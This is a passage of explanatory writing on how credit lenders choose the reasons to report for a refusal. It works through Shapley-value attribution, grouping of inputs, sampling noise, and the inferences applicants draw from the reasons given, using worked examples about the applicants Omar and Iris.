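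Even a list with high coverage can omit the most useful fact, because coverage doesn't measure how close the applicant came to approval. The lender refuses anyone with 50 or more risk points, and the applicant with 62 has four features that could lower her score by 30, 15, 8 and 3 points. If we use these numbers as attribution scores, the top two features cover 80% of the total, and they guarantee her refusal even if the other two improve. If she had scored 52, the coverage would be the same, but losing the 3 points from the smallest feature would have got her the credit. A list of the top two would omit that feature.

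### What grouping assumes

Someone has to decide which inputs belong together. Omar's monthly repayments could be grouped with his debts or with his income, depending on whether the lender wants to know how much he owes or how much he can afford. The group also needs a name that isn't too broad. "Debt" is accurate, but it leaves out that no single debt stood out, which would help Omar to know.

How to add the scores is also a choice. If Omar's car loan had counted in his favor, with a score of −0.10, his debts would have a net score of 0.20, while their absolute scores would still add up to 0.40. The net score better describes how far his debts as a whole counted against him, but it hides that one of them helped.

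Adding the scores of the inputs in a group can give a different answer from treating the group as one input from the start. Suppose a lender refuses only people who have a high card balance, an overdraft and a missed payment. If a refused applicant is compared with someone who has none of these, each has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the two debts (the card balance and the overdraft) add up to 2/3. If the lender combines the debts into a single input before the calculation, debt and the missed payment get 1/2 each. The results differ because debt makes up two of the three inputs in the first calculation but one of two in the second. Both methods are valid, but a lender should use the same one for every group it compares.

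Konuk and colleagues found that people don't judge a pair of causes by combining their opinions of each one, so adding scores doesn't reproduce how people judge groups either. This makes it hard to learn from people which reasons to show. A lender could ask a panel to rate each of its model's forty inputs as a reason for a refusal, but the four highest-rated inputs might not make the best list of four. To find the best list directly, the lender would have to ask about sets of inputs, and forty inputs form 780 pairs and 91,390 sets of four.

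A model of how people judge sets could reduce the number of questions. In the first urn experiment, the effect size model's predictions for pairs correlated at 0.83 with the average ratings, but there were only three pairs. In the second, which had many more combinations, the overall correlation was 0.67 with the extra assumption about losses and 0.26 without it. Even with that assumption, the model isn't accurate enough to choose reasons for individual applicants.

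### Close scores and conflicting lists

In Omar's original list, time in job holds fourth place by only 0.01. Software often estimates Shapley values from a random sample of comparisons because calculating them exactly takes too long, so the scores vary slightly between runs. If each score had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01, at least one of the four debts would overtake time in job in about half of all runs. Omar could then get different reasons from different runs, even if the model and his file stayed the same.

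Grouping the debts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Recent applications (0.12) and time in job (0.11) now rank fourth and fifth, and they would swap places in about a quarter of runs. The lender could reduce the error by using a larger sample. It could also report every input whose score is too close to the fourth-highest to tell apart, but without grouping, that would mean giving Omar all eight.

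Methods can also disagree without any random error. Suppose Omar's four debts always rise and fall together, and of these the model uses only his card balance. An attribution that breaks the correlation gives the card balance 0.40 and the other debts zero, so debt comes first. An attribution that preserves the correlation gives each debt 0.10, so none of them is in the top four. The two lists still share three of their four reasons, which would count as 75% agreement, although only the first list mentions the largest factor. Grouping the debts resolves this particular disagreement, because both methods give them a total of 0.40.

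### What people infer from the reason given

People also draw conclusions from which reasons someone gives. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, give the example of Suzy, who has to pass tests in both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. Her flatmate remembers that Suzy knows one subject well and the other badly, but not which is which. Suzy says she got in because she passed anatomy. Her flatmate will probably conclude that anatomy was her weak subject, although Suzy hasn't said so.

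Kirfel and colleagues explain this by supposing that listeners consider what a speaker would have said in each possible situation. When an outcome needed two causes, people usually name the less expected one, so Suzy's explanation makes most sense if she was likely to fail anatomy. In their first experiment, participants knew how the causes combined and inferred how normal the named cause was. In the second, participants made the reverse inference. Both results held for statistical and prescriptive norms.

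These inferences work well when the speaker chooses causes as people do. A rough calculation shows what can happen when software chooses them instead. Suppose Iris knows that missed payments are rarer than short credit histories, but doesn't know whether her lender refuses applicants with either fault or only those with both. She considers the two rules equally likely, and the lender tells her only that it refused her because of her missed payment.

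Suppose she also expects the lender to choose as adults did in Ozdemir and Walker's first experiment, where 78% named the less expected event when both were needed and 21% did when either was enough. The probability that the lender requires both faults then becomes

0.78 ÷ (0.78 + 0.21) = 0.79.

She would then be fairly confident that correcting one fault is enough. But suppose the lender's software reports the input with the highest Shapley value, uses all applicants as the baseline and settles ties alphabetically. Under the rule that requires both faults, the missed payment has the higher score. Under the other rule, the two faults tie, and "missed payment" comes before "short history" alphabetically. The software would give the same reason under either rule, so her probability that correcting one fault is enough should have stayed at 50%.

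Iris could also draw a false conclusion about other applicants. Suppose she knows that the lender refuses only applicants with both faults, and it tells her that it refused her because of her short history. She may infer that short histories are unusual, as Suzy's flatmate inferred that passing anatomy was. In fact, 60% of applicants have one. The software may have named the short history only because it compared her with someone who had a missed payment and a long history.

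The number of reasons can mislead in a similar way. If a lender always prints four, the length of the list doesn't show how many factors mattered. An applicant with one serious fault would also see three minor ones listed, and might spend months correcting them. Omar's original list, by contrast, is too short. If he assumes that it includes every important reason, he will conclude that his debts were not a concern, and he may borrow more before he applies again.
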